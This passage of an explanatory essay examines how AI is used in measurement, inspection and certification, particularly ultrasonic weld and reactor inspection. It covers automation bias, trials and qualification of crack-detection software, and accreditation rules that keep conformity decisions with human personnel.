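# Automation bias and accountability when AI supports measurement and certification decisions

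## How measurement results become certificates, and where AI comes in

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified requirements. Laboratories test, inspection bodies examine, and certification bodies issue certificates that buyers and regulators rely on. Much of the evidence consists of measurements, and some of these bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to read measurement data, flag defects and draft findings. The usual safeguard is a person who checks the machine's output and signs for the result. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It affects how well that check works, and therefore who can fairly be held accountable for a wrong certificate.

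A weld in a steel pressure vessel makes a convenient example. The buyer wants evidence that the weld contains no dangerous crack, and cutting it open would ruin it. An inspection body therefore examines it with ultrasound, one method of non-destructive testing (NDT), which means looking for flaws without damaging the part. Suppose that the specification allows no crack deeper than 5 mm. (The figures in this example are invented, and real criteria can also turn on a flaw's shape, orientation and location.)

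### From the scan to the certificate

The field's vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a set of definitions that two international standards organisations issue jointly. It divides the work into functions. In the first, selection, the inspection body and its client decide which requirements apply, which welds to examine and what procedure to use.

The next step, determination, is gathering the evidence. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016), a psychologist's dissertation from Germany's federal materials-testing institute, describes three ways of doing this. In manual ultrasonic testing, an inspector moves a hand-held probe along the weld. The probe sends sound into the metal and receives what comes back, and the inspector interprets the signals on the spot. In mechanised testing, a manipulator moves the probe and a computer stores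 the data, but people still set up the equipment, monitor the scan and, most importantly, interpret the stored data afterwards, with several views of the same weld to choose from. In fully automated testing, the system collects the data, interprets them and makes the decision with no direct human involvement.

Reading the signals is the hard part, because no material is perfectly uniform and every weld returns some signals that don't indicate a flaw. The inspector records the signals, reports those above a set threshold, and then picks out the flaws large enough to threaten the structure. Size matters because operators in the nuclear industry and aviation may keep a flawed part in service as long as somebody regularly checks that the flaw has not grown to a critical size. In the example, the inspector finds one crack and estimates its depth at 4.6 mm.

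Inspectors also miss defects when no AI is involved. Bertović recounts a 2009 inspection of a steam generator weld in an American nuclear plant that missed five crack indications. Inspectors found them in 2012, two of them running through the full thickness of the wall. According to a later evaluation, all five had very likely been there in 2009. The root causes were organisational. The technicians were poorly briefed, and the site organisation had not made sure that its supplementary examiners applied the procedure properly. In 1989, an engine of United Airlines flight 232 broke apart after inspectors at the airline's overhaul facility had missed a fatigue crack in a fan disk, and 111 people died.

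Somebody then has to compare 4.6 mm with 5 mm. ISO/IEC define testing as determining a characteristic, so a laboratory that only tests can stop at the measured value. Inspection also includes determining whether the object conforms, in some cases on the basis of professional judgement.

The remaining functions are review, decision and attestation. A reviewer considers whether the selection and determination were suitable and adequate. For a weld, this includes whether the technician scanned all of it, followed the right procedure and used equipment in good order, and whether the results bear on the requirement. The decision is the conclusion that fulfilment of the requirement "has or has not been demonstrated", so a weld that may well be sound does not pass if there is too little evidence. ISO/IEC first gave "decision" its own entry in the 2020 edition, and much of the present argument about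 AI concerns that step. Attestation is the issue of a statement that the requirement has been met. An authorised person, who may not have seen the scan, approves this statement on the inspection certificate. Where the object changes over time, surveillance repeats the cycle.

When an independent body attests to a product, the result is certification in the strict sense. A certification body might take the inspection report on the weld, together with evidence on the steel and the design, and certify the whole vessel. The word "evaluation" can cause confusion here because it has two meanings. The product certification standard uses it for selection and determination together, according to *Evaluation*, a glossary entry of the EU Agency for Railways (ERA), whereas NDT specialists use it for reading the scan data.

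### Who checks the checkers

A buyer in another country has no way of knowing whether the inspection body is any good. Accreditation addresses this problem through formal recognition, by a national body, that a conformity assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. ILNAS's *Conformity Assessment* (2024), an overview from Luxembourg's standards institute, describes the European arrangement, in which each member state appoints a single non-profit accreditation body that exercises public authority. National accreditation bodies include UKAS in Britain, DAkkS in Germany and NATA in Australia. These bodies evaluate one another and recognise one another's work, which allows a certificate issued in one country to be accepted in another. Two organisations, IAF and ILAC, used to run the system internationally, and many documents still name them. According to BIPM's *Global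 Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a notice from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, a single successor took over both roles on 1 January 2026.

An accreditation body does not rescan the weld. It assesses whether the people who did so work to the relevant standard, and three standards matter for the example:

- ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing and calibration laboratories. The laboratory that calibrates the ultrasonic equipment works under it.
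- ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, such as the one that scans the weld and reports on it.
- ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services, such as the one that certifies the finished vessel.

The inspection standard is the one now changing. UKAS's *Transition arrangements for ISO/IEC 17020:2026* gives 27 March 2026 as the date of the new edition and 27 March 2029 as the day accreditation to the 2012 edition ceases to be valid. Until then, inspection bodies will work under one or the other. The difference matters here because the new edition names AI. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a clause-by-clause comparison, lists AI among the technologies that an inspection body must show to be suitable and adequate for use, alongside computers, automated equipment and remote inspection.

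### Uncertainty, and two meanings of "traceable"

The inspector's 4.6 mm is an estimate. Measurement uncertainty is the stated spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to the thing measured. For this crack it might be 0.8 mm either way, so the true depth could plausibly be 5.4 mm. Whether the weld passes then depends on the decision rule, which specifies how uncertainty affects the verdict. A simple rule compares the measured value with the limit and passes this weld. A cautious rule requires the measured value plus the uncertainty to stay within the limit, and fails it. The cautious rule cannot be applied if an AI system reports a depth without an uncertainty, and how to calculate that uncertainty for a trained model is a separate question.

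Uncertainty also accumulates through the calibrations behind a measurement. A measurement result is metrologically traceable if an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations, each with its own uncertainty, links it to a reference standard. For the weld, the chain might run from the depth on the screen to a steel block with artificial notches of known depth, then to a calibration laboratory's length standard, and finally to the metre. According to NATA's summary, the new inspection standard requires measurement results that significantly influence the outcome to be traceable to the International System of Units or, where that is technically impossible, to another appropriate reference.

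The same standard also uses "traceable" in a second sense. The inspection report must be "traceable to the inspector(s) who performed the inspection" and carry a signature or other approval by authorised personnel, and the inspection body must be able to follow any amended record back to the original observation. These requirements describe an audit trail, a record that lets someone reconstruct who or what produced a result and who approved it.

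A measurement can easily have a complete audit trail without a sound calibration chain, or the reverse, and AI makes it tempting to confuse the two. A vendor's software could correctly log the model version, the time, the raw data file and the name of the person who clicked "approve", yet nothing in the log would show how close a reported crack depth of 4.6 mm is to the real depth. A well-calibrated measurement may also sit in a file that no longer shows who made it. The audit trail helps establish who is accountable for an error, and the calibration chain helps estimate how large the error is likely to be.

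### Where AI can enter, and when it starts to judge

AI could take on work at almost any point along this route.

| Use of AI | At the weld | Function it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Translating an email about the date of the visit | None |
| Prescreening | Choosing which stretches of the scan the inspector will see | Selection of evidence |
| Reading and sizing | Marking a signal as a crack and giving its depth as 4.6 mm | Determination |
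| Drafting findings | Writing the passage of the report that describes the crack | Determination, and the material for review |
| Ruling on conformity | Declaring that the weld passes | Review and decision |

Even the first row needs care. UKAS and DAkkS's *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*, a joint bulletin for the bodies that the two accredit, contrasts translating internal, non-technical correspondence with translating technical documents that feed into determination. The same tool may do both, but if it mistranslates a material grade in a technical document, the error can reach the certificate.

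The bulletin sorts AI systems by how far the body relies on them: administrative support, advice or decision support, and any attempt to delegate decisions. Current accreditation frameworks prohibit the third for the review and decision functions. The distinction between the last two matters most for the disputes ahead. AI assists when a person still reaches the conclusion from the evidence, using the AI's output as one input among others. If the output settles whether the requirement is met and nobody reaches that conclusion afresh, the AI is judging.

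This distinction is clear in principle but less so in weld inspection. Suppose the AI only sizes the crack and the inspector alone decides. Once the depth is given as 4.6 mm and the decision rule is fixed, the decision is a subtraction. If the inspector does not go back to the signals, most of the judgement was in the sizing, which the AI did. Prescreening is even harder to classify. An inspector who doubts a depth can call up the raw data and measure again, but cannot question a stretch of the scan they never see. By leaving that stretch out, the AI has in effect decided that it holds no reportable flaw, and the inspector's decision covers only the rest. The ISO/IEC vocabulary standard allows the selection of data to rest on a procedure, on professional judgement or on "an automated system".

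The new inspection standard addresses some of this by requiring written methods. According to NATA, these methods must cover activities in which an inspector's judgement may rely on technology, as well as inspection results that come from AI. Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Conformity Assessment*, a trade-press article by a manager at the accreditation body PJLA, took the draft of that provision to mean that inspection bodies must define when AI-derived data are acceptable as evidence. He concludes that AI is already well governed in this field. That conclusion seems premature, because a written method cannot show how heavily an inspector relies on AI in practice, for example when many welds remain to be inspected late in the day.

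### How people go wrong with machines

Psychologists had studied that problem for decades, mostly in aviation, before AI reached weld inspection. In *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids* (1996), Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias for using a machine's cues as a shortcut in place of vigilant searching and thinking. Their definition concerns what people do with evidence, while UKAS and DAkkS use the term more loosely for overconfidence in an AI system's output. The difference matters in practice because an inspector can sincerely say that the software is unreliable and still stop looking where it marks nothing.

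The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an inspector who would have found a crack alone overlooks it because the AI left it unmarked. In a commission error, a person acts on the machine's wrong advice, for instance by accepting a depth of 4.6 mm when the signals on the screen indicate 6 mm. Commission errors can also be overcautious, as when an inspector condemns a sound weld because the AI mistook a harmless echo for a crack.

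Complacency, which overlaps with automation bias, means monitoring a machine too little because it has worked well so far. The difference is roughly between attention and judgement. A complacent inspector doesn't check the AI's marks against the raw signals, whereas automation bias can also affect an inspector who does look at the signals but trusts the mark over what they show.

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley supplied the other pair of terms in *Humans and Automation* (1997). They use "misuse" to mean relying on a machine when it is wrong, and "disuse" to mean rejecting it when it is right. People who worry about automation bias tend to forget disuse, but a reviewer who overrules correct readings also produces wrong certificates. The same person can make both errors, and Bertović observed both in one experiment with an automated aid for reading NDT data. Whether a human check improves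 on the machine alone therefore depends on how often the person corrects its errors and how often they overrule its correct answers.

People have taken three positions in response to these facts. The first is that a properly validated AI system should judge results itself, because people read scans unevenly and miss flaws that a good system would catch. The second is that AI may find, measure and advise, but a competent person must make the decision and be accountable for it. The third is that a human signature is a weak safeguard wherever the signer tends to follow the machine, so assurance has to come from somewhere else.

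## The case for letting validated AI judge results

People who favor letting validated AI judge results regard the reader of a scan, whether an inspector or a trained model, as part of the measuring system. An ultrasonic probe has to be tested for what it can detect before anyone relies on it, and they want the reader tested too. If the model finds more of the dangerous flaws than the inspector does in a fair test, they would let it read the scans. They think adding a less accurate human reader would mostly introduce errors.

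The nuclear industry already applies this reasoning to people. In the 1980s, ultrasonic inspectors were not reliably finding cracks in the piping of American boiling water reactors, and regulators came close to forcing plants to shut down until they had repaired or replaced the affected parts, according to EPRI Journal's *Building the Future of Nuclear Inspections on a Powerful Legacy* (2026). In 1989 ASME, the engineering society that writes the American code, published rules under which inspectors, procedures and equipment must pass tests on samples with manufactured flaws. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research organisation whose members include the plants' owners, administers these tests. It has more than 700 replica components with flaws of known size and position, and has carried out over 20,000 qualifications. Its staff now want algorithms to pass the same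 kind of test.

### How often people miss flaws

The case for letting AI judge results depends partly on evidence that people judge them badly. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, gives the figures that specialists usually cite. Inspectors who only have to accept or reject very simple items may err as rarely as once in a thousand times, but most inspection is harder, and error rates of 20% to 30% are typical. In liquid penetrant testing, where a dye makes surface cracks visible, studies have found detection rates of around 50%. In manufacturing, misses are much more common than false alarms, so most errors let bad parts through. Inspectors also miss defects when they have to hurry and raise false alarms when they have too much time. The recommended limit for continuous visual inspection is two hours.

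Inspectors also differ greatly from one another. Ann Speed, one of the paper's contributors, worked with a team that tested more than 1,000 airport security officers at ten airports as they searched X-ray images of bags. Differences between officers often far outweighed the effect of anything the researchers varied. The team also tried to predict who would do well from tests of eyesight, reasoning and visual search, but no test or combination explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy. Employers who want good inspectors apparently have to test them on the real task, much as they would test software.

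These numbers are a loose guide to weld inspection, because the 20% to 30% figure goes back to a 1975 publication and inspecting a suitcase differs from inspecting a weld. See and colleagues recommend better training, procedures and equipment, and don't conclude that machines should take over. They cite a 1993 study in which people, sensors and computers together typically did better than any of them alone. Inspection consists of searching for something suspicious and then deciding what it is. Their most useful finding for the AI debate is that people are least likely to do well at the search.

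Inspecting a reactor means searching a huge amount of data. The steel lid of a pressurised water reactor has 60 to 80 penetrations, small openings for metal tubes, and the ultrasonic data from them would stretch for about four miles. Anything that deserves a closer look may take up a quarter of an inch, according to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025). Analysts read the data in shifts around the clock because the reactor is offline and every day costs money. One penetration takes about 90 minutes of concentrated work. *Applying AI in the Nuclear Industry* (Czeszumska, 2025), drawing on a study for the US regulator, lists fatigue, distraction and the lack of an independent review as contributing causes when analysts have missed flaws.

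There may also be too few analysts. Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, warn of a potential shortage of certified analysts in American nuclear power, and *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes their number as declining. A shortage gives plant owners a reason to want AI whether or not it reads scans well, so it makes the case more urgent but isn't evidence that AI is accurate.

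### EPRI's field trial

*AI-Assisted Analysis of Ultrasonic Inspections* (EPRI, 2022) describes a system in which software goes through all the data from the reactor head and flags the suspicious parts. A qualified inspector then examines those parts and decides what they are. Because this is prescreening, the software in effect clears everything it doesn't flag. EPRI stresses that the software makes no final calls, but that is true only of the flagged signals. In this sense, the industry already lets AI judge some results, though its spokespeople don't fully endorse doing so.

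The developers trained the model on scans from retired reactor vessels, inspections of new components, and mockups. It is designed to detect the arc that sound makes when it scatters from the tip of a crack, and a break in the wave that travels along the surface. All the flaws in the available data ran lengthwise, so the developers added artificial signals to represent cracks running around the tube.

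Before the field trial, EPRI ran the model on old scans from an American plant where inspectors had overlooked or misjudged lengthwise flaws in several successive inspections. The model flagged 13% of the data, which included every flawed region each time. EPRI picked this case because people had failed on it, so it can't show how people and software compare on average. It is still strong evidence that software can catch flaws that repeated human inspection has missed.

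The trial took place in early 2022 during a scheduled shutdown at another American utility. The team first tried the model on data from the plant's previous inspection, and it flagged about 5% of the data. An analyst reviewed the flagged data in four hours and estimated that reading all the data would have taken nearly three days. Many of the flags came from a harmless condition at the ends of the tubes. The team retrained the model on site with three files from the previous inspection, which lowered the flag rate to 2%, and confirmed on benchmark data that it still detected flaws as well as before.

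The retrained model then analyzed the new data from all 78 penetrations as they came in. It again flagged about 2%, which cut the data for human review from 7 km to 141 m, and analysis took about four minutes per penetration. Meanwhile, the plant's regular inspection contractor analyzed all the data conventionally, and the two teams communicated only through the utility's staff. Both analyses gave the same results, and every relevant indication was within the 141 m.

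EPRI also worked out why the model had raised each flag. About 56% of flags came from weld interfaces or mechanical marks, which an inspector has to look at anyway to rule out a crack. Only about 13% were strictly false flags, with no identifiable cause in the tube.

The parallel reading makes this a better test than a demonstration, because the contractor also read the 98% of the data that the model had set aside. If the model had dropped something the contractor could see, the comparison would have exposed it. The comparison would not have revealed a crack that both missed, however, and a single reactor head contains few flaws of any kind. The trial is therefore better evidence of time saved than of the model's miss rate.

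The Finnish company Trueflaw supplied the underlying AI, and EPRI helped to develop the system, according to Trueflaw's *AI evaluation of ultrasonic test data successfully completed during field trials* (2022). Trueflaw profits if plants adopt the system, and EPRI's member utilities profit from shorter shutdowns. In a later guide for utilities, EPRI (2025) advertises a reduction in review time from four days to about four hours. EPRI also runs the American programme that qualifies inspection procedures, so it could end up administering the test for a tool it helped to build.

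### A test for the software and its reader

A field trial gives nobody permission to rely on the model. For that, American practice requires qualification, and EPRI's 2022 document proposes how a procedure that includes AI could earn it. The procedure has to achieve 100% detection. EPRI adapts the existing test in these steps:

1. The developers hand the model to the qualification body and freeze it. Any later change invalidates the qualification.
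2. Technicians collect ultrasonic data from the test specimens in the usual way.
3. The model processes the data and produces a report of flagged regions.
4. The qualification body compares the report with the known flaws. If the model has left even one flawed region unflagged, the procedure fails at this point, because a person who sees only flagged regions could never find that flaw.
5. If the model passes, a human candidate examines the flagged regions alone and makes the calls. The body marks the candidate by the normal limits on missed flaws and false calls.

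The fourth step follows from simple arithmetic. If the inspector sees only flagged data, then

probability of detection = (chance that the model flags the flaw) × (chance that the inspector recognises it once flagged).

The combined detection rate can't exceed either the share of flaws the model flags or the share of flagged flaws the inspector recognises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspector finds 80% of flaws when reading everything but recognises 95% of those in flagged regions, because there is less to read. The combination beats the unaided inspector if the model flags more than about 84% of flaws, since 0.84 × 0.95 is roughly 0.80. EPRI's case depends heavily on the assumption that people do better on prescreened data, which is an empirical question with its own literature.

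EPRI rehearsed the model's part of this test with more than five times the data that a conventional procedure qualification requires. The model flagged every flawed region, including small flaws and cracks at odd angles. It also flagged between 13% and 59% of the data, far more than in the plant. EPRI reasonably attributes this to the large number of flaws in the specimens, but a model that flags half the data is more likely to catch every flaw, so its detection rate means little without its flag rate.

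Freezing the model has a drawback. In the field trial, on-site retraining cut the number of flags by 60%, which EPRI presents as a reason for utilities to share their data. Under the proposed scheme, the same retraining would void the model's qualification. A plant that wanted a qualified model fitted to its own tubes would have to repeat at least part of the test after each adjustment. EPRI's staff now treat requalification after a change of algorithm as a priority.

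### Ringhals

Trueflaw had some experience with this kind of prescreening outside nuclear power. Virkkunen (2025), who heads the company, describes ultrasonic inspection of hollow axles at Dekra, where since 2019 inspectors have looked only at the places the software marks.

AI was first used in a qualified nuclear inspection on 3 June 2025, at the Ringhals plant in Sweden, according to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing's notice *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*. Trueflaw and EPRI supplied the system, Wesdyne carried out the inspection, and the Swedish Qualification Centre issued the qualification. Vattenfall's *PBM2 edition 6E* quotes the Swedish rules for components of this class, which require inspection systems to have been shown to detect and characterise defects reliably.

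Vattenfall, the plant's operator, wanted the AI to screen all data before any analyst saw it. An EPRI manager who worked on the project called this "kind of an aggressive first step". The qualification had an open part, on specimens that the inspectors could study beforehand, and a blind part, in which they didn't know where the flaws were. Ringhals had no suitable mockups, so EPRI shipped American ones, which the Swedish body evaluated and approved. As in the 2022 proposal, the model had to find every flaw in the blind specimens before the human part of the test could begin. The examiners then had access to the complete dataset as well as the flagged areas, which was a change from the proposal. Everyone who took the test passed.

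In the Swedish qualification test, the model flagged every flaw in the specimens, and examiners who had both the AI's help and all the data made acceptable calls. The test didn't cover examiners working from the AI's output alone, the arrangement that would rely most on the software.

Even after the qualification, the analysts at Ringhals didn't trust the model and at first reviewed all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it wasn't missing anything, and in the second of two consecutive shutdowns the plant relied on it from the start. EPRI Journal reports their confidence but not what the full review found. Flaws are rare, so a few days of agreement on mostly sound metal can show that a model doesn't raise too many false alarms, but can hardly show how often it misses a crack.

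EPRI later gave the project one of its own awards, and Energy Central's *2025 EPRI Nuclear Technology Transfer Awards* cites a cut of "up to 95%" in data review effort. By August 2026 the system was qualified for the Ringhals 3 and 4 reactors. Three American plants were using it to help the utility check its contractor's work, which requires no qualification. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had watched some of that work in the field, but the United States had not yet settled its own test for AI. The papers from an NRC technical meeting in early 2026 include a presentation on developing a qualification protocol.

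### Independent tests in the United States

The best independent figures come from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which does this work for the NRC and has no product to sell. Its researchers tested Box, Trueflaw's commercial system, on welds that join pipes of dissimilar metals, a different task from the one at Ringhals. They scanned mockups whose flaws were mostly thermal fatigue cracks, using the procedure that had produced the model's training data. They then ran the scans through the version Trueflaw supplied in April 2025, and an inspector at the highest certification level compared each marked indication with the known flaws.

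The model found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies there were about 40 in total. With so few flaws the estimate is rough, and Elen and colleagues give 95% bounds of 81% and 99%. They put the probability of a false call at 44%. Precision was also 0.44, so only 44% of the scored indications were real flaws, which implies roughly 47 false detections alongside the 37 correct ones.

The scoring was lenient in one respect. In one example, the model produced six indications for two flaws. Two counted as detections, three repeated a flaw it had already marked, and one had a size of zero. The researchers excluded the last four from the score, but an inspector using the system would still have to sort through them.

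A newer version from mid-2025 found every flaw but made more false calls. Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* lists the high false-call rate as a limitation of both versions. This trade-off is common because a detector that marks weaker signals catches more cracks but also more harmless echoes. A perfect score on 40 flaws also does not prove perfect detection. If a model's true detection rate is *p* and its misses are independent, it finds all of *n* flaws with probability *pⁿ*. Setting *pⁿ* to 5% gives the lowest detection rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is about 93% for 40 flaws. To support a claim of 99% at the same confidence, a model would have to find around 300 flaws without a miss.

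The software's 7.5% miss rate should not be compared with the human error rates of 20% to 30%, which come from different tasks, decades earlier, and count false alarms as well as misses. For a fair comparison, inspectors and software would have to read the same scans of the same flaws. The first position requires this comparison in principle, but the PNNL results cover only the software.

### Whether test specimens flatter the model

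Sceptics can accept all these results and still doubt that they carry over to a working plant. The flaws in mockups are manufactured, the metal is clean, and the developers may have trained their models on similar blocks. Elen and colleagues report a case of poor transfer in a research network separate from Box. They trained it on a steel plate with four saw cuts, then tested it on scans of a pipe section with thermal fatigue cracks. The network detected none of the 128 images with flaws, but because it correctly passed all 352 images without flaws, its overall accuracy was still 73%.

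The same experiments show that the problem varies and that developers can reduce it. A network trained on the same plate caught 262 of 270 flaw images from another pipe section, with no false alarms. On a standard scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, scores initially ranged from roughly 0.6 to 0.98. They rose to at least 0.97 when the researchers enriched the training data, for example by adding noise and shifting the images. Nobody could have predicted from the plate alone which specimen the first network would fail on. Sun, Ramuhalli and Jacob (2022), in *Machine Learning for Ultrasonic Nondestructive Examination of Welding Defects*, had already called for common data sets so that researchers could validate such models on the same material.

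Defenders of AI can fairly reply that human inspectors qualify on the same kind of blocks. If manufactured flaws are a poor guide to real ones, the inspectors' certificates are doubtful too. Test conditions may even help people more than AI, since an exam candidate is rested, alert and aware that there are flaws to find, whereas the same person at the end of a night shift has seen hours of clean data. A frozen model gives the same output for the same data at any hour. Some evidence also comes from real plants, including the old scans in which inspectors had overlooked flaws.

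The reply is a good answer to anyone who demands perfect realism only from the AI test, but it doesn't make the two risks equal. An experienced inspector who meets an unfamiliar signal can notice that it is unfamiliar and ask a colleague, while the network that missed all 128 flaw images simply classified them as sound. Two inspectors also tend to miss somewhat different flaws, whereas any blind spot in a frozen model is repeated in every plant that uses it. More therefore depends on a single test of a model than on a single test of a person, so the model's test ought to cover a wider range of material.

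Parallel runs like the one in 2022 address part of the problem, since they use real components and give the plant a second reading to compare. They take a lot of work because people still have to read everything, and it is tempting to stop once the analysts feel confident. For dissimilar metal welds, PNNL plans to study whether a model needs retraining for each site. If it does, passing a test on a national set of mockups will not be enough to justify relying on the model at a particular plant.

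### Software that issues the verdict

In all these inspections, a person still decides what a flagged signal means. Analysis without human review would need substantially more evidence and changes in regulation, as EPRI Journal acknowledged in its 2025 article on Ringhals. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a technical specification from ETSI, one of Europe's official standards organisations, already describes how software could decide conformity itself. It covers AI systems, such as a model that forecasts demand, rather than welds, but it is relevant here because software does most of the assessment.

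People first collect the requirements that apply to the system, identify the risks, and translate each requirement into a measurement with a threshold. The result is a machine-readable file, which the interested parties review and approve before the first run and again after any significant change. Software then gathers evidence such as logs and test results, calculates the measurements, and compares them with the thresholds. If the measurements meet the thresholds, the system receives a conformity status, which is withdrawn or adjusted if they later deviate. The cycle repeats on a schedule or after events such as a new model version or a marked change in the incoming data.

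How much human involvement remains depends on the assessment route. In self-assessment, the provider reviews the report before recording the status. For certification, ETSI envisages a "living certificate", where the certification body's computers continuously monitor the evidence and could automatically trigger renewal or revocation.

Comparing a number with a threshold doesn't require AI. The hard judgement lies in people's earlier choice of measurements and thresholds, and in the tools that supply the numbers. Software that applied the cautious decision rule to the example weld would reject its 4.6 mm crack every time, unaffected by fatigue or pressure from the client. But it would also pass a dangerous crack whenever the AI underestimated its size by enough. ETSI does require uncertainty assessments to cover any AI components in the measuring tools.

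Some requirements can't easily take this form. A flaw's depth is a number, but an inspector may also have to weigh its shape, its position and the loads on the part. A fixed rule covers only the combinations its writers foresaw. ETSI's own criteria reflect this limit by allowing only requirements from which people can derive measurements.

The specification is a design for a process and gives no error rates to compare with PNNL's. Its backers also have a stake in it. *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, says the institute played a key role in the consortium that worked on the specification, and presents the specification as a way to meet European law. According to the specification, however, the EU's AI Act doesn't require this form of continuous assessment.

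Under ETSI's automated route, the provider of the AI system is liable for continuously supplying sound evidence. The certification body is liable if its software runs the assessment with bias or applies the scheme's decision rules wrongly, so it would answer for verdicts that none of its employees had reached. ETSI also requires the certification body to be accredited, so it would face the existing ban on delegating the decision to AI.

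## The case for AI advice and a human decision

It is consistent to think that software finds more cracks than inspectors do and still object to letting it approve a weld. People who hold this position accept AI's help with the evidence, but they want a competent person to reach the conclusion and be able to defend it to anyone who disputes it. For accredited work, the main statement of this position is the joint bulletin UKAS and DAkkS issued in March 2026.

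### The joint bulletin

The bulletin is guidance and adds no requirements. DAkkS repeats this in its summary, and UKAS's notice to accredited organisations, *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), carries the same disclaimer. An assessor who objected to a laboratory's use of AI would therefore have to base the finding on a clause of the relevant standard. UKAS recommends the joint bulletin to senior leaders and people planning to adopt AI. It had already published a more technical bulletin for quality managers in June 2025.

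Accredited bodies must already tell their accreditor about significant changes to their equipment, resources or procedures, and UKAS and DAkkS count the adoption of AI as such a change. The notification should describe what the system is for, what data it was trained on and how it works. It should also state where in the assessment the body uses the system and how heavily the body relies on it. The accreditor can then decide whether to look more closely. For weld inspection, the degree of reliance may matter most, because inspectors can use the same crack-detection software either as a second opinion or to prescreen the data.

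The body needs more safeguards as it relies more on AI. For administrative support, it mainly has to protect confidential information and keep the tool from doing technical work. If AI gives advice, the body has to validate the system and make sure its staff are competent to use it. Where the advice affects an essential step, the body also needs processes that account for automation bias. It must not delegate the review or the decision to AI.

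To find out what this means for a particular system, the body is supposed to go through its accreditation standard clause by clause and identify the requirements that apply. An inspection body that sends its scans to a software vendor, for example, would have to check the clauses on confidentiality and external providers. Because the software helps to evaluate the weld, the body would have to validate it as a technical resource. It would also have to extend its competence criteria and training so that inspectors can recognise the software's errors, and it might have to tell customers that it uses AI. The requirements also depend on the technology. A model that keeps learning in service may need continuous validation, and a neural network may need extra measures to make its output understandable.

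The analysis can rule out the intended use altogether where a standard gives the certification decision to a competent person. UKAS and DAkkS hold that an autonomous system cannot replace that person "regardless of the system's technical specifications", so the prohibition would apply even to a model that found every flaw in every qualification test. Here they disagree with people who would let validated AI judge results. But they tie the prohibition to "current accreditation frameworks", so it could change if the standards did.

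### The clauses that reserve the decision

UKAS and DAkkS cite no clause numbers, but the clearest basis for their position is ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certification. Clause 7.5 of the 2012 edition requires the certification body to assign at least one person to review the evaluation results, and clause 7.6 requires it to assign at least one person to make the certification decision. The same person may do both if they took no part in the evaluation. The certification body must also keep authority over its decisions.

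These rules are evidently meant to prevent evaluators from approving their own work. In 2012 there was little reason to think about excluding software, so defenders of automated decisions could fairly call the exclusion a by-product of the wording. But the purpose is still relevant to AI. Separating the two roles helps because the second person comes to the evidence fresh. If the evaluator and the decision-maker both start from the same model's list of suspicious signals, both can miss a crack that isn't on the list, even if they have never spoken to each other.

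ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory standard, reserves less for people. Under clause 7.8.7 of the 2017 edition, only authorised personnel may release opinions and interpretations, and the laboratory must document the basis for them. An opinion goes beyond the measured result, for example by attributing a crack to fatigue. Clause 6.2.6 also requires the laboratory to authorise the people who analyse results, including for statements of conformity, and those who review and release results. These clauses control who may release a statement but not who has to work it out, so an authorised analyst could release an opinion drafted by a language model, whether the analyst had read it closely or hardly at all.

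Under the new inspection standard, only authorised personnel can approve the report. According to NATA, the inspection body also remains responsible for the results and any determination of conformity, even when an outside provider does part of the inspection, so a body that bought scan analysis as a service could not pass that responsibility to the vendor.

### What the revised standards add

Neither the 2017 laboratory standard nor the 2012 product certification standard mentions AI. The product certification standard is under revision, and the final draft is open for comment until 12 October 2026 according to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 17065* (2026), and until 28 October in DIN's German consultation (2026). The wording of the clauses that most directly support the ban could therefore change soon. In February 2026, before this draft went out for comment, Anastasopoulos compiled the explicit references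 to AI in three other draft standards, which cover inspection, the certification of people and certification schemes.

The most detailed rules are in ISO/IEC 17024, which covers bodies that certify people, including those that certify ultrasonic inspectors. ISO (2026) added a clause on AI, numbered 6.5, to the edition published in March. ANSI's *How NIST AI Framework Can be Used for ISO/IEC 17024 Compliance* lists six requirements from the draft:

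- verify, manage and monitor the AI so that it produces the intended results;
- validate its outcomes with experts in the subject;
- make sure that staff are competent to use and oversee it;
- provide human oversight;
- demonstrate that its use is valid, reliable and fair;
- disclose its use and obtain acknowledgement.

ISO (2026) confirms in its summary of the published edition that certification bodies are to validate AI outcomes, maintain "appropriate human oversight" and ensure competence with AI tools.

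Oversight can be a weaker requirement than a human decision. A person who monitors an automated marking system and can stop it is overseeing it, even if nobody considers each candidate's result. Anastasopoulos reads the draft more strictly and concludes that human authority must remain decisive. The word "appropriate" allows both readings, at least for steps before the certification decision, which the standard covers in separate clauses.

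By contrast, as Anastasopoulos describes it, the draft standard on certification schemes, ISO/IEC 17067, provides for conformity assessment activities that only automated tools perform, and treats those who design, deploy or operate the tools as indirectly performing the activities. This doesn't necessarily contradict the ban, since gathering and reading evidence are also conformity assessment activities, but it suggests that standards writers expect some parts of the process to run without a human.

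UKAS and DAkkS are only two of many accreditors. At the international level, ILAC (2025) reports that the growing role of AI in conformity assessment was a workshop theme at its joint annual meetings with IAF in October 2025, shortly before the Global Accreditation Cooperation replaced both organisations.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

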